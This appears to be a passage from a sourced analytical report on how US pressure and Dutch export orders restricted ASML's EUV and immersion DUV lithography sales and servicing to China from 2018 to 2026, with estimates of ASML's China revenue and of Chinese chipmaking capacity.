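A former senior official told The Wire China that US officials began lobbying almost as soon as SMIC placed the order. Over the following months they held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, according to Reuters. US Defense Department officials met their counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. The US also sought assurances from Japan, home of ASML's rivals Nikon and Canon, that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to China, according to The Wire China.

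In 2019 more senior people took over. Trump's security advisers asked the Dutch ambassador to come to the White House, according to *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a book by two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg. This may have been when an American official gave the warning quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank: "good allies do not sell this type of equipment to China". The official also pointed out that ASML depended on American components, and that Washington could stop their export to the Netherlands.

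In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague for a business summit and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale, three sources told Reuters. In public, Pompeo did not mention chip equipment but told reporters that the US wanted its allies not to "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest".

Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. According to Baazil and Koc, the hour-long meeting was mostly cheerful talk about trade, jobs and investment, but it turned serious when the Americans brought up ASML. They warned Rutte that the EUV machine must not end up in China under any circumstances. If the Netherlands allowed the export, the United States would withhold American parts, including those that only Cymer makes in San Diego, and EUV production would stop. Rutte said he understood and promised to consider the decision carefully.

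The threat gave Washington more leverage than the de minimis rule did, but carrying it out would also have hurt American companies, which depend on Intel and TSMC for their chips. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source, and without it ASML could not have built machines for those two chipmakers either.

The Americans also gave Rutte a folder of classified documents. Baazil and Koc, who know what was in it, report that the documents described Chinese chips as several generations behind. They concluded that China could catch up in one step with ASML's EUV machine, and that the chips it could then make would badly damage America's technological and military lead. The prediction that China could catch up in one step looks too strong, given how long TSMC and Samsung took to master EUV, but access to the machines would still have saved China years.

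ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls statements in the book "highly inaccurate", but the specific claims it rejects are about other matters, namely an alleged offer to act on a government's behalf and alleged breaches of agreements with governments. Reuters had also reported the classified documents five years earlier. Baazil and Koc write that the warning came directly from President Trump, while Reuters attributes it to Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, and could not establish whether Trump mentioned ASML to Rutte.

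### How the licence lapsed

The old licence had expired 18 days before Rutte arrived at the White House. ASML had applied for a new one in June, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020). Dutch authorities normally have eight weeks to decide on an application, so their deadline would have been about 25 August if they counted from the expiry date. The American warning therefore came while they were deciding. Reuters reports that the government decided shortly after the visit not to renew the licence, and that the government's public database showed no new licence in those eight weeks.

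*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024), a commentary, gives a different order of events, in which the Americans persuaded Rutte before 30 June. Reuters' version is more likely, because the Americans would hardly have needed to threaten ASML's supply of parts in July if Rutte had already agreed.

The Dutch government has not explained its decision and declined to discuss individual cases. The evidence that American pressure determined the decision is circumstantial but strong. The same government had licensed the same sale a year earlier. James Lewis of CSIS told The Wire China that the Dutch would have approved the licence if the US had left them alone.

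ASML denied in November 2019 that it was bowing to American pressure, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order*. A spokeswoman said that ASML "just follows the law" and was waiting for a licence. This explains why ASML had not shipped the machine, but not why the government had not licensed it. One of Nikkei's sources said that ASML itself had decided to hold the machine back for the time being to avoid upsetting Washington. Both accounts could be true, since ASML could not have shipped the machine without a licence.

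### What each side told the public

Nikkei reported the delayed shipment on 6 November 2019, and Reuters revealed the lobbying on 6 January 2020. Within two weeks, the Chinese and American ambassadors both gave interviews about the dispute to the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

China's ambassador, Xu Hong, was "concerned that the Netherlands is politicizing our trade relationship under American pressure", according to eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export*. Xu warned that relations between the two countries would suffer if this went on.

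The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, then confirmed that the US had been pressing the Dutch. He called EUV "particularly sensitive technology that does not belong in certain places", according to NL Times' *Dutch ASML-technology should not go to China, says American ambassador* (2020). He also said that friends do not need to threaten each other, which is hard to reconcile with the threat that Baazil and Koc describe. When asked what the security risks were, he could not name any and said he lacked technical expertise.

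Will Hunt, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Wire China that advanced chips could help China with military AI, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. According to *Focus*, a history of ASML quoted by steve.blog (2026), the company dismissed the military fears because most chips in weapons are ordinary ones that anyone can buy. That argument is reasonable for missiles but weaker for AI, which needs large numbers of the most advanced chips.

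The Dutch government presented the decision as its own, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman told Reuters that the Netherlands had sovereign discretion over such licences. AFP's *Dutch tech firm caught in US-China row* (2020) reported that in January 2020 Kaag was still "studying the risks, the security criteria and national interests" and promised a decision in due course. Nearly every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands should decide for itself, Knoop reported in Het Financieele Dagblad. Arne Weverling, a member of Rutte's party, said the minister did not need ambassadors for that. Kees Verhoeven, from another governing party, compared the country to a ping-pong ball between China and the US.

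The Dutch still take this position. In July 2026 a later trade minister told parliament that each country ultimately decides its own export policy (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*).

ASML played down the financial effect. Wennink was surprised at how long the licence was taking but expected "zero impact" on the company's finances, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), a trade-press article. If ASML could not ship the machine to one country, it would ship it to another. ASML's 2019 results support his expectation. The company sold 26 EUV machines for €2.8 billion that year, out of total sales of €11.8 billion, so one machine was worth about 1 percent of a year's sales. The longer-term loss could be much larger, because ASML was counting on billions of euros in Chinese EUV sales, according to DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms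 pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

ASML also expected its other Chinese sales to grow in 2020 whether or not it got the licence, and they did. China's share of its revenue rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2020, according to The Wire China. ASML (2021) disclosed that SMIC alone ordered $1.2 billion of DUV equipment between March 2020 and March 2021, eight times the reported $150 million price of the EUV machine.

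### Why "ban" is the wrong word

ASML held a licence to export an EUV machine to China until the licence expired on 30 June 2019, but many later accounts describe the events of that year as a ban. Fortune (2024) attributes the end of EUV sales to "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", but the US had no rule that covered the machine. CEPA writes that the Netherlands suspended the licence, and DutchNews (2026) writes that the machines "have never been exportable to China", even though ASML had been licensed to export one.

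As far as the public record shows, the Dutch government also never formally refused a new licence. *Focus* states that the Dutch "ultimately denied" it. But ASML told The Wire China in early 2021 that the government was still processing its request, more than a year and a half after it applied, though a decision should have taken eight weeks. The government had probably decided in 2019 and didn't want to put a refusal in writing because that would have provoked China. In 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* still described EUV sales as subject to licence requirements.

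Without a licence, the machine stayed out of China just as it would have under a ban, but the Dutch could have granted the licence at any time, and Washington had no veto. According to van der Lugt, the US government doubted that the Dutch would keep withholding the licence indefinitely and looked for more control over these exports. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, which restricted American companies' sales to SMIC. ASML's application was still open when Trump left office the next month. The Biden administration kept up the pressure on the Dutch and later turned to a more far-reaching US law, the foreign direct product rule.

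## How did the controls spread to older machines?

Within weeks of President Biden's inauguration in January 2021, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised EUV machines with his Dutch counterpart, and the administration asked the Dutch government to keep withholding the export licence that had lapsed in 2019. The Dutch did so, but they did not restrict immersion machines, and SMIC was using those to make 7 nm chips by July.

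By January 2025 the Dutch government required an export licence for the NXT:1970i and every later immersion model, and it had published an order extending the requirement to some measuring and inspection tools from April. The United States usually acted first, and the Dutch followed with their own rules, which were narrower at first.

### The US rules of October 2022

The United States introduced the first new controls. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. The new rules restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

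The rules added certain chipmaking tools to the US control list, mostly machines that deposit thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. They also required a licence for any item under US export law, listed or not, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. For processors and other logic chips, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nm and below, which covered SMIC's best production lines. The rules also limited how "US persons" could support such production, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* summarises.

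The new list included no lithography machines, and ASML's Dutch-made immersion machines stayed outside US law. But the rules required ASML to get a licence before sending spare parts from its US plants to advanced Chinese fabs, and its American staff had to follow the limits on US persons.

Many companies objected that Washington had acted alone. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), summarises 43 responses. Some commenters warned that foreign suppliers would fill the gap and "design out" American parts to escape the rules. BIS did not dispute that controls work better when allies share them, but it replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. Washington could persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to control their countries' machines, or extend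 its own law to cover them.

### The foreign direct product rule

US law can reach a machine built abroad in two main ways. The de minimis rule depends on the share of controlled American parts in the machine. The foreign direct product rule depends on how the machine was made, regardless of its share of American parts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains that this rule covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, as well as items from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is.

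Suppose an immersion machine worth €78 million contains €8 million of controlled American parts. That is about 10 percent of its value, below the usual 25 percent threshold, so the de minimis rule does not apply. But the machine also contains computer chips, almost certainly made with at least one American tool. The widest version of the foreign direct product rule covers a machine with even one such chip. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* that exporters could presume that any chip was made with such a tool.

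Almost any modern machine could in principle fall under US law, but BIS writes each version of the rule for particular products, destinations and buyers. A 2020 version ended Huawei's access to TSMC. The October 2022 rules added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers, but none for lithography machines.

### The understanding of January 2023 and the first Dutch order

The United States first tried to persuade its allies. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of some of their own chipmaking equipment. The governments did not publish it, so the national rules that followed are the best guide to its contents.

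The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed an order on 23 June 2023. The Staatscourant, the government gazette, published it on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. The order requires an export licence for immersion machines that meet two criteria.

The first test is how fine a pattern the machine can print. The Dutch order kept the Wassenaar list's limit of 45 nm but lowered the k1 factor in the formula for calculating pattern size from 0.35 to 0.25, which brought immersion machines within that limit.

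| Machine | Calculation with k1 = 0.25 | Result | Within the 45 nm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 | 36 nm | Yes |
| Best possible dry DUV | 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.00 | 48 nm | No |

Dry machines have no water between the lens and the wafer, so none using 193 nm light can pass the test, and those using 248 nm light fall further short.

The second test is whether a machine's overlay is 1.50 nm or better. Overlay was a sensible thing to measure because multiple patterning depends on it, but the limit covered only part of ASML's range. *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, by van Gerven, reports that ASML confirmed the order covered the NXT:2000i and later models. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still did not need a Dutch export licence.

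The order also covered specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed machines. It included some deposition tools, which affected ASM, another Dutch equipment maker. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. Van Gerven wrote that the government would probably refuse applications for Chinese customers, although the order did not mention China.

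The 1.50 nm limit still allowed Chinese fabs to buy the NXT:1980i, which TSMC had used to make its first 7 nm chips in volume. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, went on sale just before the order took effect.

### The US rule of October 2023

The US government was dissatisfied with the Dutch measures, according to a Reuters report that van Gerven cites. On 17 October 2023, it released a rule that applied directly to the older models. The rule took effect on 17 November.

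To reach older machines, BIS used the de minimis rule rather than the foreign direct product rule. It cut the threshold for American content from 25 percent to zero for certain lithography machines going to fabs that make advanced chips, so any American content would bring such a machine under US law. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes an exception for machines from a country that already had its own controls on them. At the time only Japan did, which suggests that Japan had gone further than the Netherlands in carrying out the January understanding.

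The rule covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but only for some buyers. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes them as "mid critical" immersion systems and says the rule affects "a limited number of advanced production facilities". ASML could still sell these models to Chinese fabs that made older kinds of chips.

A supplier therefore had to know what each fab was making. Several companies had asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs concerned, because two exporters might reach different conclusions about the same customer. BIS said it would name companies where it could, but that exporters would still have to make their own checks. ASML had to ask US officials to clarify what the rule covered.

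### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. These were newer immersion models, which the Dutch order had covered since September 2023. ASML said the decision affected a small number of customers in China, but did not say how many machines were involved. It expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

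The government must have acted before the end of 2023, because the licence was for shipments in that year. The revocation is often dated to 1 January 2024, which is the date of ASML's statement. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) puts the price of the machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cites Bloomberg for the claim that the government acted under American pressure. The order allowed the minister to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy.

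The Dutch licence requirement dated from 1 September and did not change at the new year. Dutch News also reports that a formal ban on exporting these models to China took effect on 1 January, but the official texts contain no such ban. The January date probably refers to when the government was expected to start refusing licences, because ThePrint (2024) reports that Chinese customers had been advised not to expect licences for these machines from then on. Some Chinese chipmakers had been stocking up in the meantime.

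### The dispute over servicing

In 2024 the Biden administration turned to the machines that Chinese fabs already owned. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and skilled engineers for as long as it runs. Refusing to service the machines would therefore gradually reduce what a fab can already make, whereas a ban on new sales limits how much it can expand.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the US government wanted ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and other companies to stop servicing equipment in certain advanced Chinese fabs. According to van Gerven (2024), the report suggested that the administration was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule if its allies did not add their own restrictions. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that a planned US rule would exempt equipment makers in the Netherlands and several other allied countries.

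The Dutch orders published up to January 2025 required licences for specially designed parts for the listed machines, and for software and technology needed to use them. None of the orders banned servicing outright, but the Dutch government could block repairs that depended on these items. Each time it added a machine to the list, it gained the same power over repairs to that machine.

### The Dutch take over the older models

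On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published an order extending its licence requirement to immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). The order took effect the next day. Immersion machines with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm still needed no licence.

The new range covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Because the US rule exempted countries with their own controls, ASML would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to ship these models. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described the Dutch as "effectively retaking oversight".

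Before the change, ASML struggled with separate licensing systems in two countries, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*. The change settled both problems, but on paper it widened the controls, because the US rule had applied only to advanced fabs, while the Dutch requirement applied to any buyer outside the EU.

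The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said officials would assess each application separately, "so this is not an export ban". The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards. The number of machines could be much higher because one licence can cover several customers, as the one partly revoked in 2023 did.

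### Why the US exempted Dutch and Japanese firms in December 2024

On 2 December 2024 Washington issued the rules it had been preparing over the summer. They restricted high-bandwidth memory and added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, with compliance due by 31 December. The first rule covered certain advanced tools going to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The second covered a wider range of tools going to companies that BIS had marked on the Entity List as involved in making advanced chips. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for such tools if they contained an American chip.

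These rules could have brought most of ASML's advanced machines under US law. But BIS generally exempted exporters from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, though not South Korea or Taiwan.

BIS explained that the exempt countries belonged to international export control arrangements such as Wassenaar and had the legal authority to control the equipment themselves. A US official quoted by Euronews (2024) said, "We need our allies on board with our controls". A rule that overrode allied governments might have reached more machines, but the United States would have had to enforce it against companies whose governments opposed it.

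Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* presents the exemptions as a form of pressure. The research firm describes them as conditional on allies adopting equivalent controls, and expected the Netherlands and Japan to tighten theirs quietly. The published rules do not quite support the claim that the exemptions are conditional. Countries on the list are exempt whether or not their controls match, while countries off the list have to show equivalent controls for the advanced tools. But the US government wrote the list and could shorten it, so the Dutch had good reason to keep their rules close to the American ones.

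Even with the exemption, a Dutch firm still needed a US licence to send an older immersion machine to one of the marked companies if it shipped the machine from a country outside a group of close American partners. It also needed one to transfer such a machine from another user in China to a marked company.

ASML first said it was "assessing the potential implications" of the rules (ASML, 2024), then told investors that it expected no direct material impact. A fuller statement, reposted in Silicon Saxony's *ASML* (2024), noted that the rules added measuring equipment, software and more Chinese fabs to the restrictions. *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* (van Gerven, 2024) pointed out that the exemption might not protect ASML for long, because the Dutch had copied American rules before.

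### Measuring and inspection tools

The Dutch did so again six weeks later. On 15 January 2025 the government published Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), which took effect on 1 April. It added no new class of lithography machine, but it covered much of what a fab needs to get good results from the machines it has:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, if they use certain light or electron-beam technologies
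- some systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1 percent or more

The first two items matter a great deal to a fab that relies on multiple patterning. The last item concerns upgrades to machines already in China. An immersion machine that processes 200 wafers an hour would reach the 1 percent limit with a gain of only two wafers an hour.

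The order also added new types of deposition and cleaning equipment to the list. ASML told the news agency AFP that it expected "no additional impact" beyond what it had reported in December, according to SpaceWar. This is consistent with the Dutch order imposing much the same restrictions as the American rules.

### Why the Dutch agreed and where they held back

Dutch ministers gave security as their reason for every step. Advanced chips could help develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and the government wanted to check who would use the equipment and for what. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher also argued that the Netherlands had an extra responsibility because of its leading position in the field.

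The security argument is reasonable, but it does not explain the timing. In 2023 the ministry judged that only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better needed a licence. In 2024 it found that the older ones could also contribute to advanced military uses. The machines were the same, but by then SMIC's 7 nm chip had shown how much a Chinese fab could do with DUV, and Washington had started to require licences for the older models itself. By adding them to its own list, the Netherlands regained control over licensing their export.

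The Dutch also had reasons to move slowly. Schreinemacher said the government had drafted its order precisely to avoid "unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips", and her successor, Reinette Klever, made the same argument in January 2025. The government described its policy as country-neutral, and none of the three orders names China. The government waited almost ten months after the US rule took effect before controlling the older immersion models, and it did not control dry DUV machines.

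### China's reply

In early July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first order, China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) called the step "potentially related" to the Dutch controls. The timing supports this, but the American rules of October 2022 were also a likely cause.

China responded more directly to the December 2024 rules. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2024), describes these measures as retaliation. The ban did not apply to the Netherlands. China may have wanted to punish the United States for writing the rules, or to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands, which still supplied and serviced its lithography machines.

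### Which government controls which machine

The table covers shipments from the Netherlands to China as of January 2025.

| Machine type | Who requires a licence | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Netherlands | Already required by 2018; the last licence for China expired on 30 June 2019 |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | Netherlands | 1 September 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | First the United States, for fabs making advanced chips; then the Netherlands, for all buyers outside the EU | United States from 17 November 2023; Netherlands from 7 September 2024 |
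| Dry DUV | Neither, for the machine type as such | – |

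## What does ASML still sell and service in China?

ASML can still sell Chinese fabs dry DUV machines and older immersion models such as the NXT:1980Di, which heise online listed in October 2025 as available to them. It also still services machines in China. Chinese fabs bought more from ASML after the export controls began to cover DUV machines than before. In 2024 Chinese customers bought about €8.9 billion of its machines, roughly four times as much as in 2022.

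### How much China buys

ASML earns most of its revenue from selling machines, which it reports as system sales, and from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own. Its past results usually give China's share of system sales, while its forecasts refer to total sales.

| Year | China's share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 15% of system sales | €2 billion |
| 2022 | about 15% of system sales | €2 billion |
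| 2023 | 29% of system sales | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% of system sales | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% of system sales | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% of total sales | €9 billion, including service |

The 2023 share comes from Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026), and the 2024 and 2025 shares come from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. Because Chinese customers cannot buy EUV machines, they account for a much larger share of ASML's other machine sales than of the total. ASML sold about €12.9 billion of non-EUV machines in 2025, about 63 percent of them to China.

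ASML underestimated this demand. In July 2025 it expected China to account for around 25 percent of its total sales that year, according to Caixin Global. China's share of system sales then rose from 27 percent in the second quarter to 42 percent in the third, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025). Part of the difference may come from comparing total sales with system sales. But ASML said in its annual report that its DUV business in China had been stronger than it expected.

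In January 2026 ASML forecast that its sales in China would fall sharply that year, to around 20 percent of its total sales, in line with China's share of its unfilled orders, according to TrendForce (2026). In October it still forecast 20 percent, but it had raised its forecast for total sales from €34 billion to €39 billion in January to €44 billion to €45 billion, according to its *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Using the middle of each range, expected sales in China rose from about €7.3 billion to about €8.9 billion.

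China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's total sales in 2024, or about €10.2 billion. The fall to 20 percent therefore comes mostly from ASML's growth elsewhere, especially in EUV, and only slightly from lower Chinese spending.

The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when China accounted for 23 percent of ASML's sales, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article puts this at about €2.7 billion, but it applies the percentage to total sales. If the percentage refers to system sales, as ASML's quarterly shares normally do, Chinese customers bought about €1.9 billion of machines, down from about €2.3 billion a year earlier.

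ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that China was still building fabs and that this should support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

Other foreign suppliers also sold more to China. In 2024, Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest suppliers in the US and allied countries, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. The commentary does not break the total down by company, but ASML's sales suggest that it received a little under a third.

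### Why purchases surged in 2023 and 2024

Some of the machines that reached China in 2023 probably filled earlier orders. Caixin Global links the surge in deliveries to ASML's backlog of orders that it had accepted but not yet filled. Chipmakers often order lithography machines a year or more before they need them, so a rise in deliveries just after a new rule may reflect orders placed before it.

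Chinese fabs also had good reason to buy early. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* argues that the Dutch gave them a two-year window to stockpile, from the US rules of October 2022 to the second Dutch order in September 2024. This is roughly right for fabs making older kinds of chips, but for fabs making advanced chips, the window for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i closed in November 2023, when the US rule on those models took effect.

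ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, rejected the stockpiling explanation. In October 2025 he called the fall he expected in sales to China a normalisation, according to GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown* (2025). Dassen had an interest in saying so, because evidence of stockpiling would strengthen the case for tighter controls. But later sales partly support him. If fabs had mainly been hoarding machines, their purchases should have slumped once they had enough, but they fell by only about a tenth in 2025, and ASML raised its sales forecast for China during 2026.

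Demand for older kinds of chips probably explains much of this. China has been building up its whole chip industry, including fabs that make the inexpensive chips in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. In ASML's *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026), Dassen said that the extra Chinese demand came primarily from makers of logic chips and was mainly to supply the domestic market. ASML's *Transcript investor call Q2 2026* (2026) specifies "mainstream Logic", the industry's term for processors and controllers made on older nodes.

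The number of chips China exported rose by only about 4 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to the trade figures that Zhang quotes. The value of those exports roughly doubled, mainly because the average price of an exported chip nearly doubled. Higher prices give fabs a reason to expand, but the rise in export value is not evidence that the machines China bought earlier were already producing many more chips for export.

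Stockpiling could still be part of the explanation. The US could tighten its rules further, so a fab that needs a machine in 2028 has a reason to order it now, even if it plans to make ordinary chips. ASML's sales figures do not separate stockpiling from normal expansion.

### How many immersion machines does China have?

AEI estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines and that its chipmakers bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024. It calculated the second figure by multiplying the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide by 70 percent, which is China's share according to CNAS. CNAS does not explain how it calculated that share, and AEI's estimate relies on it, so the two think tanks' figures do not confirm each other.

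ASML's accounts provide a rough check. In 2024 ASML sold about €3.8 billion of machines that were neither EUV nor immersion. Even if China had bought all of them, it would have had to spend another €5.1 billion on immersion machines to reach its total of €8.9 billion. At the average price of about €75 million, that is 68 machines, or just over half of the immersion machines ASML sold. China did not buy all of these other machines, so the true number of immersion machines was higher, and 90 is plausible. The older immersion models sold in China are probably cheaper than average, which would raise the number further.

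The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 70 immersion machines, out of 131 worldwide. Every model in ASML's current immersion range needed a Dutch export licence by then, so the Dutch government must have approved the export of dozens of machines to China that year.

If the figure of 90 immersion machines for 2024 is right, they made up about three-quarters of China's spending on ASML's machines that year. The same share would mean about 65 immersion machines in 2023 and 80 in 2025, or about 235 over the three years. China also bought machines before 2023 and during 2026, so AEI's "several hundred" would be a reasonable estimate for immersion machines alone.

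Counts of all ASML machines in China are less useful because they include dry DUV machines, which cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip at a practical cost. Every fab needs dry machines for a chip's coarser layers, and ASML sold 245 of them worldwide in 2024, nearly twice as many as its immersion machines. Including ASML's measuring and inspection machines would raise the count further, though they add no lithography capacity.

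### What those machines could print

AEI estimates that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. It starts from ASML's rating of at least 275 wafers an hour. A machine running nonstop at that speed would make 2.4 million exposures a year, and 90 would make about 217 million. If each 7 nm wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, as Patel and colleagues assumed for SMIC, the machines could support 3.6 million wafers a year. At the slower rate of 165 exposures an hour, which they also assumed, the machines could support 2.2 million.

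China makes far fewer advanced wafers than this. Estimates of its 7 nm and 5 nm production and capacity in 2025 range from under 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, or at most 540,000 a year. The immersion machines bought in one year could therefore print at least four times as many wafers if fabs used them for nothing else. But many of the machines print memory and older logic chips, and a fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection equipment to make chips.

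AEI also concludes that China's fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei was aiming for in 2026. This is very likely true, but the target requires few lithography machines. About 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910C's fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20 percent, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, which four or five immersion machines could expose in a year if they ran almost without interruption. At a yield of 40 percent, it would need 50,000. The target is therefore little help in estimating how many of its several hundred machines China could lose before its output of AI chips fell.

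### How a machine for ordinary chips can print advanced ones

An immersion machine that prints the finest layers of a 28 nm chip in one exposure can also print those of a 7 nm chip with multiple patterning. To do this, the fab needs better overlay, more etching and deposition equipment, and experienced engineers, but not a different type of lithography machine.

According to AEI, which cites the Financial Times, Chinese firms have also upgraded older immersion machines that ASML legally shipped to China, and used them to make more advanced chips. The most useful upgrades for this purpose would improve overlay or let a fab expose more wafers per hour.

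AEI also gives the example of a machine designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production. According to the article AEI cites, that machine is Chinese-made. The example supports AEI's point that a machine designed for older chips can help make newer ones, but it is not evidence that anyone misused an imported machine.

These facts make it hard to screen buyers. US rules depend largely on who the buyer is and what its fab makes. AEI points out that companies not on the Entity List can therefore acquire machines that listed companies cannot. CNAS adds that restricted companies can use machines they bought before the controls, or illegally obtain machines from companies the controls do not cover.

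China's access to older machines is subject to a Dutch licence requirement, which CNAS overlooks when it describes that access as "unfettered". The licence is a check at the time of sale, but it cannot guarantee what the buyer's fab will make five years later.

Hua Hong, a rival of SMIC, long specialised in older kinds of chips, so foreign suppliers could sell it equipment under lighter restrictions than SMIC's advanced fabs faced. It is now moving into 7 nm chips. Hua Hong would not have had to deceive anyone when it bought its older machines, because a fab's plans can change after delivery.

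### What servicing involves

Servicing keeps a machine running and accurate. Some of the work is ordinary maintenance, such as replacing worn laser parts and cleaning or replacing components that have been exposed to water or light. The more specialised work is calibration, in which engineers measure and correct small errors in the lenses, the moving stage that carries the wafer, and the sensors that align it. ASML says a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal in some operations. The company sends engineers to customers' fabs, who use diagnostic software to find problems before a machine fails.

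ASML also sells upgrades. Dassen said in July 2026 that many of them consist mainly of software, so a fab can install them quickly and expose more wafers almost immediately. Some upgrades for Chinese customers need a licence under the Dutch order of January 2025.

Chinese customers probably spent about €1.3 billion on service and upgrades in 2024, about a fifth of ASML's worldwide revenue from that work. This estimate is the difference between ASML's total sales to China, about €10.2 billion, and its system sales there, about €8.9 billion. Both sales figures are calculated from rounded percentages, so the true amount could be between €1.0 billion and €1.5 billion.

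CNAS reports that ASML services machines in China, despite US pressure on the Dutch government to stop the servicing. ASML can do so because the US and Dutch rules restrict some parts, software and staff but do not ban servicing.

### How fast would a machine degrade without ASML?

CNAS argues that ending maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year. Its source is one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing, who said that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. AEI gives the same interval but cites CNAS for it. The claim may be correct, but neither think tank provides data on machines that have gone without service.

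"Degrade" could also mean several things. A machine that breaks down more often prints fewer wafers. A machine whose alignment drifts by a nanometre may still be accurate enough for 28 nm chips, but not for a layer that needs several closely aligned passes. Advanced production would therefore probably suffer first, though a fab could move its best machines to its most demanding layers.

Chinese firms could do some of the maintenance themselves. They have run these machines for years and could take parts from machines they use less, and China's equipment makers could try to copy the parts that wear out most often. CNAS writes that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, but it also argues that a cut-off would force China to divide its lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. Dividing them would only make sense if they could keep at least some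 of the old machines working.

According to CNAS, the machines could last up to 30 years with ASML's support. A fab that bought an immersion machine in 2024 could in principle still be using it in the 2050s, so even ending all new sales would leave China with most of its current lithography capacity for a long time.

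## How far do Chinese AI chips trail Nvidia's?

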